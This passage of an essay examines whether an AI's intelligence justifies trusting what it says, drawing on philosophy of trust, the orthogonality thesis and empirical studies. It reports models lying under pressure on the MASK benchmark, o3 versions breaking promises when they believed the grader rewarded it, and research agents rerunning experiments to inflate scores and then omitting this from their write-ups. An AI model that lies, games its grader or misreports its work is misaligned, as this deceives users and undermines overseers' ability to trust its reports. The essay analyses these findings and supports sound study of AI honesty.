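In other cases, something blocks the behaviour. Kagan and colleagues point out that a brain doesn't lose its capacity for agency just because the body can't carry out its intended actions. In 2006, the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues examined a woman who showed no outward sign of awareness after a car accident. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis, a brain scan showed the same kind of activity as in healthy volunteers, and a different kind when they asked her to imagine walking through her home. The scan gave her a way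 to respond. But the researchers could interpret her scan only because they had scanned healthy people doing the same tasks, and we have no such comparison for a new kind of mind.

No test can detect intelligence in a system that has no effect on anything we could ever measure, inside or outside it. Our observations would be equally likely whether or not the system was intelligent, so in the formula of Orseau and colleagues we would multiply the prior odds by one. Odds of 1 to 4 would stay at 1 to 4 however long we watched. The score of MacDermott and colleagues would be zero, because a system can't score for a goal it can't affect, but they warn that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. Such a system could even meet Pittman's definition, if it learned, reasoned and solved problems without any measurable effect.

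## Whether intelligence gives a reason to trust

Suppose we have established that a machine is intelligent and has goals, and it tells us that a bridge is safe to cross. In his post on trust for Capitol Technology University, Pittman suggests that we can trust such a machine.

### From agency to belief

Pittman treats trust as an attribute of information. A prover can show that some information is reliable, a verifier confirms that the prover has the knowledge, and a mediator carries the information between them. When someone reads his post, Pittman is the prover, the reader is the verifier, and the reader's phone or computer is the mediator. He says the reader trusts the information, not the device.

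His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Knowing something from information requires trusting the information.
2. Trust requires a prover, a verifier and a mediator.
3. A synthetic intelligence can be the prover and a person the verifier, with technology as the mediator.
4. Trust through technology is essential to being human, so it will naturally extend to synthetic intelligence.
5. Therefore, as long as a synthetic intelligence shows agency, we can believe the information it gives us.
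6. The assurance of trust therefore rests on how we build and monitor the mediator.

Step 4 is a prediction that people will trust synthetic intelligence, while step 5 implies that this trust would be justified. These are different claims, since people sometimes trust those who deceive them. Step 5 also introduces agency, but no earlier step explains why agency should make information believable. Step 6 doesn't help either, because a secure channel can transmit false information as accurately as true information.

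The argument would work if the verifier checked the information itself, but then agency would be irrelevant. When a machine gives you two factors of a large number, you can check them by multiplying, whatever sort of machine it is. Pittman's verifier only has to confirm that the prover has the knowledge, which doesn't show that the prover is sharing it honestly.

### A competent liar

A person selling a house knows that its foundations are cracked. The seller has learned a lot about houses, reasons well, and has solved the problem of hiding the cracks. The buyer asks detailed questions and can tell from the answers that the seller knows the building thoroughly. The seller then emails the buyer that the foundations are sound, and the email arrives unaltered.

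The seller meets all of Pittman's conditions, but the buyer would be wrong to believe the email. The seller's intelligence makes the lie more convincing. Agency also gives the seller a reason to deceive the buyer, whereas a broken thermometer can mislead us only unintentionally.

The argument is missing the premise that a synthetic intelligence will try to tell us the truth when it knows the answer. With this premise, the argument works: the machine knows whether the bridge is safe, it tries to tell us, and the mediator delivers the message intact. But the premise doesn't follow from the machine's agency or its abilities to learn, reason and solve problems, and Pittman doesn't argue for it.

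A small calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose we ask the machine a yes-or-no question. Let $a$ be the probability that the machine's own belief is right, and $h$ the probability that it is honest about this question. If it is dishonest, it says the opposite of what it believes. Assuming that $a$ and $h$ are independent, the probability that its answer is true is

$$P(\text{true}) = ah + (1-a)(1-h).$$

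The second term covers a dishonest machine that is mistaken and so tells the truth by accident. If $h$ is 0.9, improving the machine's knowledge from $a = 0.6$ to $a = 0.99$ raises the probability of a true answer from 58% to 89%. If $h$ is 0.3, the same improvement lowers it from 46% to 30%. If $h$ is 0.5, the probability is 50% however much the machine knows. Greater ability is therefore a reason to believe the machine only if we already think it is more likely to be honest than not.

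Asking a machine whether it is honest can't tell us whether to trust it, because a dishonest machine would also say yes. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, makes a similar point about AI companies. A company's stated commitment to ethics can't show good intentions by itself, because it has to be accompanied by ethical behaviour in practice. Rosenstock therefore asks how hard a signal is to fake. A long record of true answers is harder to fake than a promise, but a dishonest machine can still answer truthfully until lying serves its goals better.

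### Trusting and relying

Most philosophers think that trusting someone involves more than relying on them. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier proposed that the difference is good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will. As a first approximation, Baier describes trust as accepting that someone could harm you through ill will or indifference, but not expecting them to.

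We can also sensibly rely on people we don't trust. Baier says that after someone has poisoned food in a shop, customers may rely on other shoppers' fear of the security guards to prevent it from happening again.

Good will may not be the right addition, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of a confidence trickster who relies on a victim's good will but doesn't trust the victim. We also seem to trust strangers without assuming they have any particular good will towards us.

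Katherine Hawley proposed that trust depends on a commitment instead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch and lets you eat the leftovers. If there are no leftovers one day, you have no right to feel betrayed. But if you had planned to eat together, and your colleague knew you were counting on it, you may reasonably expect an apology. On Hawley's account, trusting someone means believing they have a commitment and relying on them to meet it, whatever their motive.

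Karen Jones's original account of trust combined good will with the expectation that the other person will be moved by the thought that you are counting on them. Her later *From Trust to Trustworthiness* drops good will as a separate requirement. On this account, a person is trustworthy to you in some area if they are competent in it and would treat your counting on them as a compelling reason to act. Someone who helps you only out of fear doesn't qualify, because they would stop once you could no longer punish them.

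The house seller is untrustworthy on all three accounts, and none of the three failures is a lack of intelligence. The seller has no good will towards the buyer, breaks a commitment to answer honestly, and treats the buyer's dependence as an opportunity.

### Whether a machine can be trusted

People disagree about whether we can trust a machine or only rely on it. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025, first published in 2020) applies Baier's and Jones's accounts of trust to AI. It concludes that if trust requires the right kind of motivation, AI systems don't seem suitable for the trust we place in people. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reviews both sides of the dispute. It reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger considers the term "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, and that others object to it because AI has no emotions or can't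 be held responsible.

Talking about trustworthy AI may also encourage a false picture of AI. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) warns that it adds to the tendency to treat AI systems as human. The paper compares our relationship with AI partly to those with people and partly to those with social systems and organisations. The second comparison seems useful, because when we trust a bank, we expect it to keep its commitments but don't usually imagine that it has feelings.

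Jones's original account, however, already left room for artificial agents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying that we can only rely on machinery, but "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". This may be the best case for Pittman's link between agency and trust. If a synthetic intelligence has agency, it may be the kind of thing that can be trusted, but that doesn't make it trustworthy. The house seller is also an agent, which is why the buyer can feel betrayed and not just disappointed.

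Other philosophers try to explain trustworthiness without human motives. According to *Beyond the algorithm*, Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp base it on a machine's obligations, which come from its functions. A machine gets some functions from its designers' intentions and others from a history of successful performance. If it is strongly disposed to fulfil both kinds, it is as trustworthy as it can be. It doesn't need good will, although good will would add something.

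This works well for a program that looks for tumours in scans. A language model's function is less clear when people use it for everything from poetry to tax advice. *Virtues for AI* reports the objection that functions are too narrow to make a system trustworthy in general, and compares the virtues of current AI systems to those of a knife rather than a knight. A system's function can also conflict with the user's interests. If a company designs a chatbot to sell unnecessary insurance, and the chatbot has long done so, it fulfils both kinds of function when it misleads a customer. Simion and Kelp could add a duty not to deceive, but that duty would need a source other than the chatbot's function.

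*Trust in Medical AI* distinguishes trust between people from trust in AI. Both involve reliance, risk and adherence to ethical principles, but people can trust AI without assuming it has human characteristics. This is reasonable as long as people keep the two kinds of trust apart, because someone who trusts an AI system in the weaker sense may start to expect a friend's loyalty from it.

Believing a machine requires evidence that it will give true answers, whether we call this trust or reliance, but the distinction affects what evidence we need. We can usually rely on a clock because it has kept good time before. An agent's past behaviour may have depended on what it stood to gain, so it may behave differently when its circumstances change, even if its abilities stay the same.

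### Ability, benevolence and integrity

In 1995, the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman divided trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* describes ability as skill in the relevant area, benevolence as willingness to act in the truster's interest, and integrity as adherence to principles that the truster accepts. The paper cites a later meta-analysis of 132 studies as support for this division across various organisations. That evidence comes from people's working relationships, so it doesn't show that the division is the best one for machines, but the division is still useful for finding what is missing from an argument for trust.

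A person can have some of the three characteristics without the others. Suppose you are in a lawsuit and the other side has an excellent lawyer who follows the rules of the court. You can expect the lawyer not to forge documents, but you can't expect them to point out your strongest argument. The lawyer has ability and integrity, but no benevolence towards you. A kind and honest friend with no legal training has benevolence and integrity, but not the ability. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* notes that researchers have argued that we can trust and distrust the same party in different respects.

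Most definitions of intelligence, including those of Pittman, Wang, and Chen and colleagues, cover only ability. Legg and Hutter's measure counts reward in any environment, including ones where deception increases reward. In an environment that works like poker, a good bluffer scores higher than an otherwise equal player who never bluffs.

Some definitions include features that sound closer to honesty. Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system can recall facts without making things up. Passing is evidence that it can give accurate answers, but not that it always will. They also test whether it understands other minds, a skill that can be used to comfort people or to swindle them. Richardson and colleagues include accountability to people who can challenge the work, which is perhaps the closest to integrity, although the house seller could respond to every challenge with a better lie.

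Ability still matters to trust. Jones points out that being trustworthy requires noticing when people are counting on you and for what, which can take considerable social skill. A machine that misunderstands the question can't reliably help us, even if its intentions are good.

Intelligence might also make a machine honest out of self-interest. A machine that deals with us every day could work out that we will stop listening if we catch it lying. The political scientist Russell Hardin based a theory of trust on this sort of motive. In his view, someone is trustworthy if they take your interests into account because they want to keep their relationship with you.

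*From Trust to Trustworthiness* uses one of Hardin's examples to argue against him. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, an army officer and a merchant called Trifonov use army funds for their own profit, an arrangement that benefits both. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov refuses to return the money he has borrowed and denies that there was ever an arrangement. He had met the officer's expectations only while doing so was profitable, and greater intelligence would have made him better at judging when to stop meeting them.

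### Any intelligence with any goal

Trifonov and the house seller show that human-level intelligence doesn't guarantee honesty. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives a reason to doubt that a much more intelligent being would see that lying is wrong and stop. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, an extremely intelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

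Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A good method for finding plans can serve any goal, harmful or helpful. He accepts some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis gets some support from David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate action without a desire. If Hume is right, a machine could learn that lying is wrong and still have no desire to stop. But Bostrom doesn't think his thesis depends on Hume. Even if moral beliefs had some power to motivate, for example, a strong enough desire could always override them.

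Bostrom also sets aside richer ideas of rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will happen on a Tuesday, so he prefers agony next Tuesday to mild discomfort on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side, but says the man could still be excellent at making plans, and would therefore be intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

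The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are common. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people exaggerate the danger when they infer that hostile AI is likely from the fact that it is possible. Any salary can go with any taste in music, but someone's salary may still be evidence of what they listen to. Intelligence could likewise turn out to be some evidence of honesty in the machines people build, but showing this would take experiments, not a definition.

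*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the claim about possibility. The strong version says that almost any intelligence can be combined with almost any goal in every environment, while the weak version requires this in only some environment. The paper's counterexamples affect only the strong version. The weak version is enough to block a proof that intelligence guarantees honesty, because a single environment with highly intelligent liars would refute the guarantee.

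### Two meanings of intelligence

The orthogonality thesis is best known as part of an argument that AI could cause human extinction. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) reconstructs the argument with two premises. The first is that AI much more intelligent than people is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. The conclusion is that such AI threatens humanity's existence, because its goals could be anything.

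Müller and Cannon object that the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first premise needs general intelligence, which is like ours but greater. A program that only looks for good chess moves won't escape anyone's control, however well it plays. To be dangerous, it has to take account of facts outside the game, such as that it can't win if someone switches it off. The second premise needs instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. People can also reflect on their goals and change them, sometimes for moral reasons, so Müller and Cannon expect a machine with greater general intelligence to be able to do the same.

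They compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to give up one battle to win the war. They ask why a Go program that can conclude it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent couldn't also conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. They add that a powerful instrumental system could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

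Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go program considers bank robbery and electricity only because they affect its chances of winning. It can also consider whether to change its goal, but it will use its current goal to decide. If a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will normally find that switching would lead to fewer paperclips, and so keep its goal.

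There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine starts caring about ecosystems, and offers to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if it agrees. The first machine then changes its goal because that is the best way to get paperclips.

Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider an idea from being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes us less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "winning isn't everything" is false by the program's own standard of value, a more intelligent program will be less likely to accept it.

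This reply assumes that the machine has a fixed final goal and no better standard for judging that goal. Häggström admits some circularity here. He says the reply would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true in a suitable form: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent who knows them will act on them. He doubts that all three are true, but doesn't rule it out. It is also unclear whether every intelligent machine would have a single fixed goal. People often don't seem to have one. Häggström is inclined to think this is because we are confused about what we want, but we might simply not have such a goal.

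Müller and Cannon's objection therefore weakens the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, but it doesn't give us a reason to believe what an intelligent machine says. We would have that reason only if the machine reflected on its goals, reached the right moral conclusions, including that it should tell us the truth, and acted on them. A moral machine might still lie to us for our own good. Baier describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. The babysitter may have good will but is still untrustworthy, because the parents didn't leave that decision to the babysitter.

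### Building values into the definition

Bostrom can separate intelligence cleanly from goals partly because of how he defines intelligence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects this separation. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. The paper concludes that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden, and that a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclips is highly unrealistic.

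This account is plausible for animals, but the values are the animal's own. A young cuckoo begs for food from birds of another species, whose chicks it has usually pushed out of the nest. Its needs shape its behaviour effectively, which is why the other birds shouldn't trust it. A synthetic intelligence might also have quite different values, since it needn't have evolved in the same way.

We could instead put the right values into the definition, and call a machine intelligent only if it can learn, reason and solve problems, and also has the good judgement to use these abilities honestly. If such a machine knows the answer to our question, we can believe what it says. The house seller is no longer a counterexample, because the seller isn't intelligent by this definition.

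But now we have to establish that a machine is honest before we can call it intelligent. Suppose our tests make us 95% sure that a machine has the three abilities, and we think a machine with these abilities has a 60% chance of being honest. Under Pittman's definition, we are 95% sure that the machine is intelligent, but only 60% sure that it is honest if it is intelligent. The new definition guarantees that an intelligent machine is honest, but it lowers the probability that this machine is intelligent to $0.95 \times 0.6 = 57\%$. The probability that the machine has the three abilities and is honest is 57% under either definition.

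In the same way, we could define a doctor as someone with a medical degree and a licence who always gives honest advice. We could then trust every doctor to be honest, but a degree and a licence would no longer be enough to show that someone was a doctor.

Honesty is also harder to test than most abilities. A dishonest machine can pass a test of honesty by telling the truth whenever it suspects that someone is checking, whereas pretending to be good at mathematics won't help it solve unfamiliar problems. Passing is therefore weaker evidence of honesty when the machine is better at recognising tests.

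A more modest definition might require only good judgement about the limits of one's own knowledge. A machine that meets it would say "I don't know" when it doesn't know, which would prevent many honest mistakes. This definition would be easier to test, because we can compare the machine's confidence with how often it is right. But the house seller knows where the cracks are, so this kind of judgement wouldn't protect the buyer.

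Including honesty in the definition also moves it away from the ordinary meaning of intelligence, and Carnap allowed such a change only if it brought some benefit. Most people would call a brilliant fraudster intelligent. If the definition excluded such people, we would need another word for the ability to learn, reason and solve problems that makes them more dangerous than stupid fraudsters, and we would still have to ask whether a machine with that ability was honest.

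## What experiments show about capability and trustworthiness

Even if almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, more capable machines might still be more honest in practice. Language models are good for testing this because there are many of them and they differ widely in ability.

### Safety scores that measure ability

*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, compares dozens of language models on tests of safety and of general capability. The more capable models scored higher on many of the safety tests, but this may only mean that those tests were measuring capability. "Safetywashing" means presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

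One example is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions from people and models. At first, larger models did worse because they had learned more of the misconceptions, but even larger models then did better. Neither trend is strong evidence about honesty, since a model that repeats a misconception may be mistaken rather than dishonest, and a model that stops repeating it may just have learned more.

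A low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety test good. Random scores wouldn't correlate with capability, but they wouldn't measure safety either.

### Separating honesty from accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a later test, was designed to separate honesty from knowledge. It compares a model's statement, $S$, with its belief, $B$, and the truth, $T$. The model is accurate if $B = T$. It lies if $S \neq B$ and it intends someone to believe $S$. A model that sincerely repeats a misconception is therefore honest but inaccurate. The earlier calculation about whether to believe a machine's yes-or-no answer used $a$ for accuracy and $h$ for honesty.

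The benchmark has 1,500 scenarios, each about a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt pressures the model to say something false, for instance by asking for a press statement that would sound worse if it were truthful. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally three times, with two indirect questions added if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second language model identifies what each answer claims, and a program compares the claims. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their final verdict matched the automatic method's in 86% of cases.

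Of ten well-known models from 2024 and early 2025, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of the scenarios, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 27%. Models also often evaded the question or had no consistent belief, so the remaining answers weren't all honest.

To address the objection that a model writing a press statement is only playing a part, Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its previous answer had been a lie. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdict 84% of the time. This shows that the model could usually tell that its statement was false, but a model playing a part could do that too. Ren and colleagues built the intention to mislead into the scenarios and didn't check for it separately. Whether the model meant to mislead hardly matters, however, to anyone who reads the press statement and believes it.

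Ren and colleagues ranked 27 models by the amount of computation used to train them, a rough indicator of capability, to see whether more capable models were more honest. The ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy, where 1 would mean exactly the same order, and −0.60 with honesty. Models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but also to lie more.

The negative correlation may exaggerate how dishonest large models are. The honesty score is the percentage of scenarios in which a model doesn't lie. A model can't lie without a consistent belief, and smaller models have consistent beliefs less often. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief in 50 of 100 scenarios and lies in 30 of those, while a large one has a consistent belief in 90 and lies in 45. The small model scores higher, 70% against 55%, although it lies in 60% of the scenarios where it has a belief and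 the large model lies in only 50%. The safer conclusion is that honesty didn't improve along with accuracy.

### Changing honesty without changing size

Later results suggest that honesty depends heavily on how developers train and adjust a model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a way to make a model more honest by altering its internal activity while it writes. This raised the MASK score of Llama-3.3-70B from 54% to 81% without making the model larger. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), using a more conservative version of the score, reports about 45% for its own model and 88% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In the original study, simply instructing a small Llama model to be honest and truthful raised its score by 12 percentage points.

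*Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that models were more likely to be honest if they reasoned before answering, but *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) warns that better reasoning may make deception more sophisticated. Both could be right, since reasoning can help a model detect that it is about to lie and can also make its lies more convincing.

### Systematic and random errors

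Honest models also make mistakes, and it is easier to guard against some mistakes than others. Suppose you ask a model the same multiple-choice question 30 times. If it picks the same wrong answer every time, its error is systematic, which statisticians call bias. If it picks different answers, much of its error is random, which they call variance. The two add up:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

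In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied whether very capable AI is more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving unpredictably. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

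The longer the models reasoned, the larger the random share of their errors became. When Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question by length, the longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more incoherent, so the trend wasn't only due to hard questions needing more thought.

Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The random share of those errors fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The random share can rise even when random error falls. For example, if a small model has an error of 0.40, with 0.20 from variance, and a large one has an error of 0.15, with 0.10 from variance, the random share rises from 50% to 67% while the variance halves.

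We can reduce random errors by asking a model the same question several times and averaging the answers. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini that averaging reduces variance but not bias. Averaging ten answers, for example, cuts the variance to about a tenth. This works for questions, but it doesn't help when an AI agent has already done something that can't be undone, such as deleting the wrong file.

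Hägele and colleagues conclude that capable AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their measure supports this only weakly, because bias and variance are poor signs of whether a system has a wrong goal. A model that has learned a false formula makes the same mistake every time without pursuing a wrong goal. The house seller could tell each buyer a different lie in pursuit of the same goal.

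The tasks also had correct answers, and the researchers saw no sign that training had rewarded the wrong thing. They worry that when training does reward the wrong thing, systematic error could dominate as models become more capable.

### Pleasing the grader

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automatic one, scores what the model does. The model may learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever the grader rewards. If the grader rewards honesty, both kinds of model will be honest, and an ordinary test can't distinguish them.

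Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, told them apart by changing what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run aimed at capability, with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt might not have worked, because the model could have disbelieved it or realised that it was being tested.

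Both copies then got a programming task that they could finish only by using a restricted tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the percentage of attempts in which they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
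| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version kept its promise more often than the earlier one when they believed the grader wanted honesty, but broke it far more often when they believed the opposite. Testing them only under the first belief would have suggested that further training had made the model more honest.

A similar trend appeared in choices unrelated to honesty, such as which kind of quotation mark to use in a program. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, company leaders and an invented European law. Their preferences among those three changed much less, so they weren't just becoming more obedient in general. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please one particular party, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right party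 each time.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't show that the o3 that customers used would have broken its promises so often. The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The later version had received more reinforcement learning and was presumably more capable, so the experiment can't separate the effects of training from those of capability. Training seems the likelier cause, because the grader is part of the training process.

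### Overstated results

Models can also mislead people without invented documents or explicit pressure to lie. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a method for training AI models. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that people had recently published and neither model had seen. After an adjustment for speed, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5's achieved none.

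The models' own write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their working notes showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing. Sol's write-up didn't mention them. Both models also described their methods as more original than they were.

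According to Owen and Bye, the claims about originality weren't directly false, but they left out that the methods did little or already existed. MASK would miss this kind of deception because it tests only for false statements, not omissions. Owen and Bye can't say how much the inflated results were due to deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but in any case a reader who believed the write-ups would have been wrong about what the models had achieved.

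The newer GPT-6 Astra got a higher score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had apparently learned about in training. Its write-up omitted the fact that it had rebuilt part of that method. Three models on one task are too few to establish a trend, but in this case the more capable model's report was not more candid.

### What improves with capability

Only ability, not benevolence or integrity, clearly rises with capability in these studies. More capable models have more knowledge and more consistent beliefs, and they make fewer mistakes. Integrity, meaning saying what one believes and keeping promises, doesn't reliably improve with capability. None of the studies measured benevolence directly. The closest evidence is the o3 experiment, in which later versions gave less weight to what users wanted when the grader rewarded something else.

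These trends may not hold for other machines. A handful of companies trained most of the models in much the same way, and each decided how much effort to put into honesty. A correlation between intelligence and honesty across their models reflects those decisions as well as any connection between the two traits. If developers began to train their largest models especially hard for honesty, the correlation could become positive even if intelligence itself had no effect on honesty.

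The results may not carry over from one kind of dishonesty to another. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) measures how often models only pretend to comply with a harmful request. Across nine models, that rate had no significant correlation with lying on MASK. Nine models are too few to rule out a fairly strong positive or negative correlation, but a good MASK score is not yet a reason to expect honesty in general.

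### Trusting what seems intelligent

People often decide whether to believe a system without any evidence about its honesty, and they may judge it by how intelligent it seems. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) studied this with 410 adults in the United States in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their own answer. The advice came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy.

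The participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. The ratings averaged 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. When asked separately whether ChatGPT was conscious, 43% of participants ruled this out completely.

When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent switched more often. A fairly typical difference of 25 points in the intelligence rating corresponded to about 8 more percentage points of switching. Colombatto and colleagues call this a strong relationship. The evidence that it exists is strong, but the effect is modest compared with the standard deviation of participants' switching rates, which was about 37 percentage points.

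People who attributed more experience to ChatGPT took its advice less often, though the size of this effect is very uncertain. For consciousness, the correlation with taking advice was −0.10, and the data gave strong evidence against a positive one. Yet people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25. Measuring only how much people said they trusted ChatGPT would therefore have given the wrong idea of who followed its advice.

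Colombatto and colleagues didn't vary how intelligent ChatGPT seemed, so they can't show that seeming intelligent causes trust. People may instead call ChatGPT intelligent because they already rely on it. The questions were also factual, and little depended on the answers. Someone asking for advice about a marriage might care more about whether the adviser has feelings.

### Trust that matches reliability

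Trust is calibrated if it matches how reliable something actually is. Over-trust means expecting more reliability than there is, and under-trust means expecting less.

In the quiz, following the advice neither helped nor hurt accuracy. The participants' first answers were right 62.7% of the time, the advice 62.5%, and their final answers 63.1%. Each question had two possible answers, so when a participant disagreed with the advice, exactly one of the two answers was right. Since the advice and the participants were about equally accurate overall, each must have been right in about half of the disagreements. Switching was therefore about as likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one as to correct a mistake.

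Participants with more accurate advisers were not significantly more likely to take the advice. They had little chance to learn which advisers were good, because the quiz gave feedback only on whether they remembered the advice.

Trusting a system too much becomes harmful when it is very reliable on most questions but not all. Suppose you would get 75 of 100 questions right alone. An AI system gets 95% right on 80 ordinary questions, but only 50% on the other 20, where its operator profits from a false answer. Impressed by its intelligence, you expect it to be right 95% of the time on everything and always follow it. You get $76 + 10 = 86$ answers right, which is better than 75, so your trust seems justified.

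But on the 20 questions where the operator has an interest, you would have got 15 right by yourself instead of 10. With calibrated trust, you would follow the system on the 80 ordinary questions and use your own judgement on the other 20, and get $76 + 15 = 91$ right. If the next version gets every ordinary question right but is no more honest about the other 20, it will seem more intelligent, and you will have even less reason to suspect the answers you should be checking.

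## Trusting an answer without trusting its source

We can sometimes check a machine's answer without knowing whether the machine is honest, and checking an answer may be far easier than finding one. Anyone can confirm in a minute that each row, column and box of a completed sudoku contains every digit once, so nobody has to trust the person who filled it in.

Checking can work even when we couldn't recognise the right answer ourselves. Suppose a friend says two brands of cola taste different, but you can't taste any difference. You can toss a coin to decide which to pour, hide the bottle, and ask your friend which it is. If your friend is right twenty times in a row, the colas almost certainly differ, even though you still can't taste it. In the 1980s, computer scientists developed this idea into the interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. Pittman uses the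 same two roles, but in an interactive proof the verifier tests the claim itself as well as the prover's knowledge.

### Proving that two graphs are different

A graph here is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same apart from their labels if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, with two lines meeting at each point. But no renaming turns one into the other, because the hexagon is in one piece.

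This is easy to see with six points. With only 20 points there are already about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ ways to rename them, and a verifier can't try them all. If the graphs are the same, the prover can simply supply a renaming that works, and the verifier can check it line by line. If they are different, there is no such renaming to show. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for the prover to convince the verifier anyway:

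1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier shuffles the labels of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.
4. The verifier compares the reply with the coin, then starts again with a new toss and a new shuffle.

If the graphs really are different, the shuffled graph matches only one of them, so a sufficiently powerful prover always gets it right. If they are the same, the verifier was equally likely to produce that shuffled graph from either one. It contains no information about the coin, so even an infinitely intelligent prover can only guess. The probability that a cheating prover survives $k$ rounds is

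$$P(\text{survives } k \text{ rounds} \mid \text{same graph}) = 2^{-k}.$$

After 20 rounds, this chance is 1 in 1,048,576. Even a verifier who starts by thinking there is a one in a thousand chance that the graphs are different should end up about 99.9% sure that they are.

The verifier doesn't need to know anything about the prover's intelligence or motives. The calculation is the same even if the prover is hostile or is relaying somebody else's answers, as Jones did at chess. But the verifier does need a fair coin that the prover can't see. A prover that has hacked the verifier's computer can pass every round, so the verifier still has to trust its own equipment.

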